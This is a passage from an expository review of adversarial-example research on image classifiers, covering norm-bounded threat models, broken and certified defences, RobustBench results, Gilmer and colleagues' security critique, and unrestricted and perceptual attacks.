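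Within a norm ball, a refutation is a single file. Anyone can subtract the original image, measure the difference and run the model. Researchers have needed this check often. In early 2019 Carlini and colleagues could cite seventeen papers in support of their statement that most proposed defences soon turn out to rest on incorrect or incomplete evaluations. After Carlini and Wagner's attacks on defensive distillation and on detectors, Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 how to attack defences that obscure the gradient. As Dong and colleagues describe it, there are two main cases:

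- Some defences transform the image first, for example by JPEG compression, which leaves the attacker with no useful gradient. She substitutes an approximate gradient for that step and carries on.
- Other defences add randomness, so that the gradient differs on every run. She averages it over many runs.

In both cases the errors had already been in the norm ball. Defenders then began to include adaptive attacks in their papers, but when Tramèr and colleagues re-examined a group of these defences in 2020, they could still break many of them. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern for input transformations, denoisers and detectors, where a defence works against known attacks until someone develops a stronger attack or just tunes an old one better.

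Researchers who favour the norm ball see this history as evidence that the method works, because the false claims were specific enough for others to refute. That seems right, but it supports fixed rules more than norms. For malware, a computer can check whether an altered file still runs and does its damage, without using a norm. The norm ball's particular advantage is that it provides an automatic check for photographs, where the alternative is to ask people.

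### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every defence takes much expert time, and different experts will do it differently. In 2020, Croce and Hein therefore introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to tune. The set includes both attacks that use the model's gradients and attacks that only query the model, so a defence that merely hides its gradients should not appear robust. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) made AutoAttack the standard test for a public leaderboard. It also invited adaptive attacks from outsiders, to limit the risk that defenders would design models specifically to survive these four attacks.

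By the end of 2020, RobustBench listed four proposed defences with robust accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, hardly better than the 0.00% of an ordinary network. Two of the four had appeared at leading conferences. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training had kept nearly all of its measured robustness through three years of better attacks, scoring 44.04% compared with the 45.8% they reported in 2017. The record at the time was 65.87%, set by a model with 91.10% accuracy on clean images.

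*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's best results with the best accuracy of any ordinary model. CIFAR-100 is a dataset of small images like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes.

| Test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
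| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

All four records belong to MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies networks after training, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, perhaps from an earlier state of the leaderboard. When Bunzel wrote in July 2026, the leaderboard had no model newer than 2024, so it seems that either progress on this test has slowed or people have stopped submitting. The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 budget, so the two robust accuracies are not directly comparable.

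Part of the gap in clean accuracy arises because the best ordinary models use different architectures. When Bunzel compared robust models only with ordinary models of the same architecture, the robust models' accuracy was on average 4 to 14 points lower, depending on the test.

To judge whether the loss of clean accuracy is worthwhile, Goodfellow proposed working out how often a model would have to face attacks before the robust version made fewer errors overall. For one ImageNet defence of 2018, he got 7.1% of inputs. The same calculation can be done for the current records, assuming that the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong and that all errors count equally. On CIFAR-10, the robust model gains 75.28 points on attacked images and loses 5.9 on clean ones, so it makes fewer errors overall once attacks exceed $5.9/(5.9 + 75.28)$, or about 7.3% of inputs. On ImageNet the threshold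 is about 16.4%. The true thresholds could be higher, because robust accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper bound. Few ordinary uses of image recognition can expect attacks at such rates, although a single error may do far more harm in a security application.

### Current certified results

Certified methods escape the cycle of attack and repair because no later attack can overturn a proof. Randomized smoothing is one of the two leading approaches for L2 balls, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). The other is to build networks with a known Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast the output can change: if the input moves by a distance $r$, the vector of class scores moves by at most $Lr$. Brau and colleagues give the resulting certificate for L2,

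$$\text{radius} = \frac{\text{top score} - \text{second score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With $L = 1$ and a lead of 0.2, no change shorter than about 0.141 can alter the answer. Unlike smoothing, this proof needs only one run of the network and has no chance of error. Any ordinary network without attention layers also has a Lipschitz constant, but the bound on it that can be computed quickly is usually so large that the certified radius is close to zero. Designers therefore constrain each layer to $L = 1$ and train for a large lead. Attention layers, which are central to language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network built on these layers, certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

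*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters. On CIFAR-10, with extra training images from a generative model, its best network classified 92.7% of clean images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 81.7% at an L2 radius of 36/255, falling to 55.8% at 108/255. The clean accuracy is close to that of the best model on RobustBench, but the ball is far smaller. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 change of 36/255 moves each value by about two thirds of one step out of 255. The L-infinity test allows eight steps.

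On ImageNet they certified 41.2% at the same radius, with 57.0% clean accuracy. A separate network trained for radius 1 reached 22.4% certified and 41.0% clean accuracy. Cohen and colleagues had already certified 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 with randomized smoothing in 2019, so on large images, gaining certainty and speed still means losing considerable accuracy.

For L-infinity balls, many methods build on interval bound propagation, which tracks the range that every value inside the network could take if each input value moved by up to $\epsilon$. The answer is proven if the lowest possible score of the top label is above the highest possible score of every other. The ranges widen from layer to layer, so training has to keep them narrow, usually at some cost in clean accuracy. One method, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted mixture,

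$$(1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{bound}},$$

where the first loss comes from an ordinary attack and the second from the proven ranges, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains. No method wins outright. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) finds plain interval propagation among the best for those who put clean accuracy first, while MTL-IBP and a related method, SABR, do better for those who put certified accuracy first.

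Brau and colleagues stress that all these certificates establish that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A model that is confidently wrong about an image can have a valid certificate that it will give the same wrong answer throughout the ball. Certified accuracy counts only images that the model classifies correctly to begin with and, like every other norm-bounded test, assumes that the correct label is the same throughout the ball.

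## The security case against norm-bounded perturbations

Researchers have often cited security as their motive for developing defences for image classifiers. One paper quoted by Gilmer and colleagues called small perturbations a "major security concern in real-world applications of DNNs" (deep neural networks), and many others implied that the changes were dangerous because nobody would notice them. Gilmer and colleagues argued that if the norm ball describes a real threat, somebody should be able to name a product worth attacking and a person with a motive to attack it, and explain why that person has to keep the changes too small to see.

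### Attackers with a motive

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (Gilmer et al., 2018) starts from systems that people already have reasons to attack. A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to evade software that compares the stream with the copyrighted original. The match must stay watchable, but it doesn't have to look unaltered, because the viewers are on the pirate's side and will put up with a cropped picture, a wide border or a camera pointed at a television screen. Someone who posts compromising pictures to harass another person has to evade a filter for prohibited images while keeping the victim recognisable. The people who see these pictures are neither allies nor opponents, and it makes little difference to the harasser whether they notice the editing.

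Spammers and malware authors have even more freedom, because they don't have to start from a given input. Sophisticated malware authors already encrypt the harmful part of a program and randomise the code that decrypts it. Two defence papers had nevertheless assumed that malware authors change only a few of the features that a detector extracts. Gilmer and colleagues found this implausible, since attackers pay attention to the defender's features only when that helps them. They still saw value in imperfect detectors, because one that relies on features that are hard to alter can be useful against attackers who have little to gain.

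Stealth seems to matter more in an attack on a voice assistant, where the attacker hides a command to unlock a door or buy something in a voicemail or a television advertisement, but only if someone is in the room to hear the recording and the device obeys without answering aloud. If the device confirms the order, the listener learns of it, and if the room is empty, the attacker doesn't need to hide the command. Even when stealth matters, the attacker can make her own harmless-sounding recording instead of slightly changing someone else's. The manufacturer can also respond without improving the classifier, by having the device notify its owner of every command. A thief trying to open a stolen phone that uses face recognition has no observer to worry about and can show the camera anything she can make.

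Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker needed an indistinguishable perturbation, and found no compelling case. They agreed that subtlety often helps, because it lets an attacker deny what she did or keep doing it for longer. But if a subtle change doesn't work, she can make a larger one or start from a different input, so a defence that stops only subtle changes makes the attack less convenient without preventing it.

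### Stop signs, licence plates and cheques

The defence papers that mentioned applications tended to choose from a short list, most often the stop sign attack, in which an attacker alters a sign slightly so that self-driving cars misread it and crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could instead knock the sign over or put a bag on it. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle, whereas a computed perturbation may not transfer to the system in the car. Even without attackers, car makers have to handle missing signs and pedestrians whose T-shirts have road signs printed on them.

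In another proposal, a driver perturbs her licence plate so that traffic cameras misread it. She has some reason to keep the plate looking normal, since the police might stop her. But people may review the photographs, and anyone who gets a ticket by mistake can contest it, so a misreading will usually lead a person to look at the photograph. Mud, a retractable cover or a spray that overexposes the photograph would defeat the human reviewer as well. Similarly, a forger who perturbs a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount will be caught if a bank teller compares the image with the transaction. An intruder who wears specially patterned glasses to impersonate an authorised person at a guarded checkpoint will be caught if the guard looks at the matching photograph. A good prosthetic disguise would work better because it would also fool the guard.

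In these last three cases, a small perturbation causes the machine to make an error but does not fool a person, so it does not help the attacker if that person has the final say. If no person looks at the input, the attacker has no need for subtlety. An attack therefore requires an invisible change only when an observer would object to a visible one but would not correct the machine when the input looks normal.

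Four months later, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) described something close to this in *AdVersarial*. They studied ad blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. When an attack succeeds, the user sees an ordinary advertisement that the blocker failed to remove. The ad network has white-box access because it can download the blocker and study it offline. The blocker has to decide in close to real time. The network wants to show particular advertisements, so it can't keep trying new ones until one gets through. Tramèr and colleagues perturbed advertisements, disclosure logos and other page content, and fooled all seven visual detectors they tested, with a 100% success rate. They called the standard threat model "entirely appropriate" for this application.

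Ad blocking is a good counterexample, and Gilmer and colleagues had acknowledged that one might be found. But it still doesn't determine which norm to use or how large a perturbation to allow. An ad network wants to avoid disturbing the user, and a visible but tasteful change of background might work as well as invisible noise. In another of the attacks, a Facebook user posts an image that makes the blocker hide a different user's post, and that attacker can start from any picture. For such cases, Gilmer and colleagues advised working on the particular application and measuring what happens there, which is more or less what Tramèr and colleagues did.

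### The test set attack

Gilmer and colleagues check any proposed threat model by asking whether the attacker could succeed without perturbing anything. In what they call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. If the model errs on a share $e$ of ordinary inputs and the attacker draws inputs independently, this takes $1/e$ attempts on average.

An attacker can submit clean images until the model misclassifies one. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues used for comparison gets about 5% of clean images wrong, so she needs about 20 attempts on average. Their adversarially trained network gets about 13% wrong, so she needs about 8. If she has only ten attempts, her chance of at least one success is 40% against the ordinary network and 75% against the robust one. Gilmer and colleagues list eleven papers whose defences also increased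 test error, which makes this attacker's job easier. They concluded that researchers should assume that a loss of test accuracy makes a system less secure unless they can argue otherwise for their application.

For a real but commercially unimportant example, they searched Twitter for people who had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog. The successful images included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. These people presumably had no special expertise in machine learning and knew nothing about the network or its training data. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog post about the paper, advises designers to worry first about "an army of internet trolls" trying whatever comes to mind.

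The attack works only for an attacker who can choose the inputs and will accept any error. The ad network meets neither condition. The gap between 20 attempts and 8 matters only when attempts are scarce or expensive, because an attacker with unlimited free attempts will beat both models.

### Two attacks on the MNIST defence

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a defence, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, outside the L-infinity ball it was built for. The network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack in its original tests, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues allowed any change that left the digit clearly readable, to represent the harasser who has to keep her victim recognisable.

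Their first attack altered only the background. They defined the foreground as every pixel brighter than 0.7 and every pixel within two horizontal or vertical steps of one, and let the attacker change the rest freely. The digit stayed legible against a visibly corrupted background, but the network's robust accuracy was 0%.

In the second attack, they drew a line across the image at a random position and angle. The attacker only needed to be able to send images to the network, with no access to its parameters, architecture or training data. The network made a mistake after a median of 6 queries. An attacker submitting unaltered digits would need about 83 attempts on average, given the network's clean error rate of 1.2%.

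Neither attack breaks the defence under the rule that Carlini and colleagues later set out, because Mądry and colleagues never claimed robustness to such changes. But the defended network scored 0% against the background attack, and no network can score lower, so the defence gave no protection against that attack. The line attack doesn't show the same thing, since an ordinary network might have failed sooner. A larger perturbation budget wouldn't have helped, because the altered images lay so far from the originals under every $L_p$ norm that a ball big enough to contain them would also contain images of other digits.

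### Goodfellow's dissent

In a separate subsection of the paper, Goodfellow disagreed that higher test error implies lower security. His co-authors had reasoned that a classifier with errors in a larger volume of the input space should be easier to attack. Goodfellow thought volume was usually the wrong thing to measure. His fast gradient sign method produces a single point for a given image and budget. Together, these points take up no volume, yet most undefended networks get them wrong with very high probability, and an attacker can find them in one step. For security, he wanted to know whether errors are easy to find, whether an attacker can repeat them, and whether other models share them, which would let the attacker prepare an attack on a copy. In his lecture a few weeks earlier, he had said he would prefer a model that is less confident when it is wrong, or one with some randomness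 in its answers so that a mistake does not recur every time.

Mądry and colleagues' results give him some support. When they showed their robust CIFAR-10 network images designed to fool an ordinarily trained copy, its accuracy fell only from 87.3% to about 86%. The robust network makes more mistakes on clean images than the ordinary one, but it shares few of the mistakes that an attacker can find using an ordinary network.

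Suppose a website bans any account whose first upload its filter catches, and the filter is one of these two networks. An amateur who submits an ordinary image gets past the ordinary network about 5% of the time and the robust one about 13% of the time. An expert who can compute gradients on the filter almost always gets past the ordinary network, but gets past the robust one only about half the time. Gilmer and his other co-authors are therefore right about the amateur, who does better against the robust network, and they have some reason to think that amateurs are common. Their general rule does not hold for the expert, who does better against the ordinary network.

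### How common attacks have to be

Goodfellow's threshold for when a robust model pays off comes from comparing models on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. He thought it too optimistic to assume that nobody would ever attack and too pessimistic to assume that every input is an attack. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that are attacks. Let the ordinary model have accuracy $a_0$ on clean inputs and $r_0$ on attacked ones, and let the defended model have $a_1$ and $r_1$. The defended model makes fewer errors overall when

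$$(1-q)\,a_1 + q\,r_1 \;>\; (1-q)\,a_0 + q\,r_0,$$

which rearranges to

$$q \;>\; \frac{a_0 - a_1}{(a_0 - a_1) + (r_1 - r_0)}.$$

The numerator is the accuracy that the defence loses on clean inputs, and $r_1 - r_0$ is the accuracy it gains on attacked ones. If an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has 95% accuracy on clean inputs and 0% on attacked ones, and Mądry and colleagues' robust network has 87% and 50%, the threshold is $8/(8+50) = 8/58$, or about 14%, so roughly one input in seven would have to be an attack. The threshold for the current leaderboard record is about half that.

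Goodfellow's figure of 7.1% comes from a plot that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce. It applies to an ImageNet defence that Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Logits are the raw class scores that a network turns into probabilities, and the method penalises the network when a clean image and its attacked version produce different logits. Against attacks with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network. Each model's accuracy on the mixture is a straight line in the attack rate $q$, so a compromise between two other models can be less accurate than the better of them at every $q$. Their version of ordinary adversarial training was more accurate than logit pairing on clean images and more robust than the undefended network, but it was not the best choice at any attack rate.

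The 7.1% figure did not hold up for long. In July 2018, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked the defence again in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They ran up to 1,000 attack steps within the same ball, where Kannan and colleagues had used at most ten, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. They tested the models that Kannan and colleagues had released, and were told that the published figures came from unreleased ones.

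If the original model was as weak as the released one, the threshold rises from 7.1% to about 78%. A threshold of 7.1% and a gain of 27.2 points imply a loss of about 2.1 points on clean images. With a gain of only 0.6 points, the defence helps overall only when the share of inputs that are attacked exceeds $2.1/(2.1 + 0.6)$, or about 78%.

Even with accurate figures, the calculation holds only for attackers who stay inside the norm ball. The robust network gains nothing against the background attack on MNIST, so the threshold is 100% and no attack rate makes up for the small loss of accuracy on clean digits. Goodfellow also noted that a more vulnerable model may be attacked more often, which would count in favour of a defence. Like robust accuracy, the formula is an average, so it has little bearing on an attacker who needs only one error.

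### The argument without attackers

Much of this criticism does not apply to researchers who don't claim to be improving security. If they use the norm ball to label images outside the dataset, it does not matter that no pirate or spammer would stay inside it, and the scenarios and the criticism of the stop sign are irrelevant. The test set attack is mostly irrelevant too, although lower accuracy on clean images harms any user, whether or not an attacker is present.

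The MNIST result is harder to dismiss. A network that did very well against perturbations inside the norm ball failed completely when only the pixels around the digit changed, which is disappointing if the goal is for networks to recognise digits as people do. Gilmer and colleagues remark that a method that could handle content-preserving changes in general would be exciting even without a security motive.

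Their complaint about measurement also still holds. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. They expected this difficulty, which had led to a series of broken defences, to persist. They suggested a more reliable measure, which involves choosing several families of changes that leave an image's content intact, leaving some out of training, and testing on those. This test does not search for the worst case, and they did not expect it to be enough against an intelligent attacker. But a model that fails on images with random lines added will certainly fail against someone who chooses the lines carefully.

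The most far-reaching claim that doesn't depend on there being an attacker is that adversarial examples are ordinary errors found by deliberate search. Gilmer and others studied an artificial dataset on which an attacker could reliably find mistakes even when the model's test error was below $10^{-8}$. They proved that the only way to make networks much more robust to L2 changes on this dataset was to reduce test error significantly. They had no such proof for photographs. Later, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gave experimental and theoretical evidence that, in image classifiers, adversarial examples and mistakes on randomly corrupted images have the same underlying cause.

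A simple calculation makes the connection plausible. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and suppose that the boundary of the correct class is flat near that image. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move the image across it, and that part also has standard deviation $\sigma$. If 1% of the noisy copies cross, the boundary is $2.33\sigma$ from the original image. A typical noisy copy is $\sigma\sqrt{3072}$, or about $55\sigma$, from the original. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is, even though 99% of the noisy copies are classified correctly.

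Ford and colleagues therefore recommended that researchers who propose defences consider testing them on benchmarks such as ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with corrupted images. Such a test can also expose a faulty evaluation. If the decision boundary is flat, moving it farther from the inputs must reduce the error rate under noise. If a defence appears to move the boundary but does not reduce that error rate, the attack used to evaluate it may have failed to find the errors. This is only a rough check because real boundaries curve, but it takes no skill to run, unlike an adaptive attack.

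## The case for attacks defined by meaning or appearance

Most of the attackers whom Gilmer and colleagues described care about what a picture shows, and few of them care how far its pixels have moved. One response is to drop the norm and require only that people still recognise the content. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, turned this into a definition. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look realistic to people, $o(x)$ the label that people give to an image $x$, and $f(x)$ the classifier's label. An unrestricted adversarial example is then any member of

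$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

This definition requires neither a starting image nor a distance. Norm-bounded adversarial examples are the members of the set it defines that lie within $\epsilon$ of a correctly classified test image with the same true label. Read literally, the definition also includes any ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong, so the test set attack counts too. Song and colleagues gave the example of an attacker who makes a new stop sign, perhaps in another font or size, instead of putting stickers on an existing one. Drivers would still stop at it, and nobody would compare it with an original.

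The difficulty is $o(x)$. Inside a norm ball, researchers assume that the label stays the same, and outside it somebody has to find out.

### The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples challenge

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest, with Goodfellow among the organisers, in which people would label the images. The task was to tell birds from bicycles. People can do this reliably on almost any picture, and ordinary classifiers can do it perfectly on clean test images, but nobody could easily program it by hand. The dataset has 30,000 images, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019).

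*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) proposes a contest in which a defender publishes a model, with its code, that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. An attacker can then submit any picture, including new photographs, 3D renderings, composites made in an image editor and the output of generative models. At least three people check each submission. It counts only if all of them are certain that it contains one of the two objects and not the other, which rules out a bird riding a bicycle. The object must also be complete, unobstructed, real (or a photorealistic rendering) and large enough to fill half of the image. The attacker breaks the model if it gives the wrong label to a single valid picture.

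Defenders faced no penalty when their model abstained on an attacker's image. A model that always abstained would never make a mistake, so each entry also had to classify at least 80% of a private set of clean images correctly. Brown and colleagues wanted models that make no confident mistakes, because a system that detects its own uncertainty can take a safer action. For example, a home assistant can ask its owner whom to text when the request is unclear.

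Half of the prize money would go to the first defence to survive for 90 days, and attackers would share the rest. The organisers planned to publish new attacks every week, and each new defence would have to withstand all earlier attacks. A model with 99% robust accuracy would lose under these rules, which are much closer to the conditions spammers work under than to the standard test.

It is less clear what a win would have shown, because a model could win by abstaining on every bird that looked slightly unusual. That might be good enough for a system with a person to fall back on, but it would not mean that the model recognises birds as people do. An attacker who only wants to disable the system might also be satisfied with abstentions.

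Brown and colleagues also tried to estimate what fraction of possible images the standard test covers. They divided the number of images within an L-infinity budget of 16/255 of an ImageNet test image by the number of possible images of that size. They reported one in $10^{4494}$, although their formula gives about one in $10^{47354}$. Neither figure is a strong argument, because nearly all possible images are noise and show neither a bird nor a bicycle.

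The warm-up before the contest used three fixed attacks. Two were norm-bounded, and the third rotated and shifted the image. The organisers knew that fixed attacks are easy to beat for the wrong reasons. They wrote a few lines of code as a "defence", which added a little noise to the image and rounded the model's output to 0 or 1. It stopped both norm-bounded attacks completely without improving the model.

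The full contest seems never to have opened. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% against all three attacks. On the front page of the challenge's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, the organisers still say they are verifying this entry and preparing to launch the full version. The code was last changed in September 2020, according to Good First Issue's directory entry for the project, *unrestricted adversarial examples*. So the best-known attempt to get away from norm-bounded perturbations produced a leaderboard on which two of the three attacks were norm-bounded. A later contest, which its organisers describe in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), aimed to find stronger attacks.

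### Images from generative models

Song and colleagues had a cheaper way of getting labels. They trained a generative adversarial network, a system whose generator turns a list of random numbers $z$ and a label $y$ into an image $g(z, y)$ of that class. If the generator is good, a request for a 3 produces a 3, and the attacker knows the correct label because she asked for it. She then searches for a $z$ that minimises

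$$-\log f\big(t \mid g(z,y)\big) \;+\; \lambda_1 D(z, z^0) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c\big(y \mid g(z,y)\big).$$

The first term is small when the classifier under attack gives a high probability to the wrong label $t$. The second, $D$, penalises values of $z$ far from a random starting point $z^0$, since otherwise the search might return the same picture every time. The third is small when a separate classifier $c$, trained along with the generator, still assigns the image to class $y$.

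Generators sometimes produce images that don't belong to the intended class, so Song and colleagues showed each image to five crowd workers and took the majority vote. Their targets included two networks with certified robustness on MNIST. For one of them, the certificate guaranteed that L-infinity changes of up to 0.1 could succeed on at most 5.8% of training images. The workers confirmed that 88.8% of the generated digits that fooled this network belonged to the intended class. For the other network, the figures were 35.0% and 86.6%. Song and colleagues said this didn't break either defence, because the certificates cover a different threat model.

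Every image in the test had already fooled the network, so the 88.8% success rate is the share of those images that people accepted as valid. The share varied a lot between digits, and for the 1s it was only 57.3% against one network and 48.3% against the other. *AT-GAN* (2019), which proposes a rival method, argues that the separate classifier's agreement cannot ensure that an image looks realistic to people.

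Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network was also vulnerable to generated digits. The best public norm-bounded attack at the time succeeded against it on 10.4% of images, while the generated digits succeeded 85.2% of the time. But when Song and colleagues gave the valid digits to a network of the same design with ordinary training, it classified 95.1% of them correctly, so most of them were not difficult in general.

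### Colour, texture, patches and diffusion models

Other attacks start from a real photograph and make changes that are large when measured by a norm. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) used a network that colours greyscale photographs using colour hints at a few points. Their attack adjusts the hints until the coloured photograph fools the classifier. To keep the result plausible, it takes true colours from regions where only one colour looks right, such as a grey road, and allows more change in regions that could be any colour, such as an umbrella. A second attack copies texture into the photograph from a similar-looking image of the class the attacker wants the classifier to predict. Both attacks fooled ordinary ImageNet classifiers at least 98% of the time.

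Adversarial training helped little against the recoloured images. Bhattad and colleagues made images to fool one network and tested them on two others. Depending on the settings, the ordinary network misclassified 7% to 17% of the recoloured images, and the adversarially trained one misclassified 10% to 19%. Adversarial training did help against changes in texture, where the error rate was 2% to 7%, compared with 11% to 22% for the ordinary network.

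Bhattad and colleagues tested whether people would notice the changes by showing 598 crowd workers pairs of images for three seconds each and asking which one was realistic. The preference score is the share of trials in which workers picked the altered image, so 0.5 means that they could not tell the two apart. The researchers reported averages of 0.476 for colour and 0.433 for texture and concluded that workers had a hard time telling the images apart. In their detailed results, however, each of these numbers belongs to a single setting of the attack, and the four settings average about 0.45 for colour and 0.42 for texture. Two norm-bounded attacks in the same study scored 0.506 and 0.497, which means that they were even harder to spot at a glance than the new attacks.

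In a patch attack, the attacker covers part of the scene with a visible, computed pattern, such as a sticker on a stop sign, and leaves the rest unchanged. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, count patches as unrestricted attacks because people can see them but still recognise the object.

More recent attacks use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise from it in many small steps, often while working on a compressed version called a latent. Small changes to the latent tend to alter the content of the image, such as the shape of an object, where changes to pixels would add speckle. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, describe three of them:

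- DiffAttack changes the latent directly and uses the model's internal attention maps, which record how the parts of an image relate to each other, to hold the structure in place.
- AdvPP draws images from a product of two probability distributions. One favours images that the classifier mislabels, and the other favours images with the same meaning as the original.
- ACA maps the photograph to a point in the latent space and moves from there through nearby realistic images until the classifier errs.

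Some of these methods do limit how far the latent may move, but that sets no fixed limit on the change to the pixels.

### Perceptual distance in place of a norm

Laidlaw and colleagues took a more cautious route, keeping a ball around each image but changing how they measured distance. Ideally, the ball would contain every image that people cannot distinguish from the original. Nobody can compute the true perceptual distance, so they used an approximation called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang and colleagues had introduced in 2018. LPIPS compares a neural network's internal activations for the two images.

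Let $g$ be an image classifier with $L$ layers. At each position in layer $l$, the network computes a list of numbers. LPIPS scales every such list to length 1, which gives $\hat g_l(x)$, and divides by the square root of the layer's width times its height so that large layers do not dominate. It then joins the results from all the layers into one long vector and takes the Euclidean distance:

$$\phi(x) = \left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1 h_1}}, \ldots, \frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_L h_L}}\right), \qquad d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2.$$

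Zhang and colleagues also fitted weights to human judgements of similarity, which Laidlaw and colleagues left out. In their neural perceptual threat model, the attacker may use any $x'$ with $d(x, x') \le \epsilon$. Their strongest attack maximises

$$\big(\text{best wrong score} - \text{correct score}\big) \;-\; \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x,x') - \epsilon\big)$$

and adjusts $\lambda$ until the result lies inside the bound. Perceptual adversarial training is Mądry and colleagues' min-max objective with this ball in place of the norm ball and a faster version of the attack in the inner step. The network that measures the distance can be a separate one, or it can be the network in training, in which case the ball changes shape as the network learns.

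The method depends on whether LPIPS agrees with people. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this with seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. Crowd workers saw two images for one second each, with a quarter of a second between them, and said whether they were the same or different. From about 14,000 answers, the researchers calculated how often people noticed each attack. The correlation with LPIPS was 0.94 when AlexNet, an early image classifier, measured the distance. L2 distance did worse even than LPIPS computed with an untrained network. The 0.94 is a correlation between averages over whole attacks, so it does not establish that LPIPS is reliable for any single image, and an attacker looks for exactly the images on which it fails. (A perfect distance is probably too much to ask for, since there is a proof that finding one is as hard as the classification task itself.)

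They then tested networks on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The spatial attack bends the image slightly, and the JPEG attack changes the values that the JPEG format stores. "All five" is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under all the attacks listed above it.

| Test | Ordinary training | L-infinity training | L2 training | Perceptual training |
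|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.1 | 81.7 | 75.3 | 72.6 |
| L-infinity | 0.0 | 55.7 | 46.1 | 45.0 |
| L2 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 41.0 | 37.7 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 10.8 | 56.6 | 53.0 |
| Spatial | 0.0 | 4.6 | 22.8 | 51.3 |
| Recolouring | 2.4 | 37.5 | 31.2 | 45.1 |
| All five | 0.0 | 0.5 | 12.3 | 32.5 |
| Strongest perceptual attack | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

The network trained with perceptual training saw none of the five attacks during training, yet it classified 32.5% of images correctly under all of them, compared with 12.3% for the next best network. Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by showing that attacks that people notice about equally often have similar distances under LPIPS, a perceptual metric, but very different $L_p$ distances. A moderate LPIPS bound can therefore cover all five attacks, while an $L_p$ bound would have to be very large.

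The five attack methods were "unseen" in the sense that they were new to the network, but most of the images they produce lie in or near the ball it had trained on. On CIFAR-10, the perceptual networks also lacked much of the robustness that norm-bounded training provides. Against L-infinity changes of 8/255, the better perceptual network overall kept 28.7% accuracy, while a network trained against such changes kept 49.0%.

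The most damaging result is in the last row, where the perceptual network kept only 2.4% accuracy against the strongest attack within its own threat model. The perceptual ball around nearly every image therefore contained an error. The network had become more resistant to five known attacks, but it was far from robust to changes that people cannot see.

Even complete success against imperceptible changes would not stop most of the attackers Gilmer and colleagues describe. A ball of imperceptible changes captures more accurately what they call indistinguishable perturbations, but it still excludes visible changes, such as the wide border a pirate adds around a boxing match.

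### Whether an unbounded attack is valid

The obvious objection to dropping the norm bound is that nobody can tell a successful attack from an image that has turned into a picture of something else. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) proposes an attack without a bound, but acknowledges that the strength of different attacks is hard to compare fairly without a norm. Fazlija and colleagues found that many papers either didn't assess how their images looked or relied on automatic measures, and that none of the studies with human raters could support a statistically sound conclusion.

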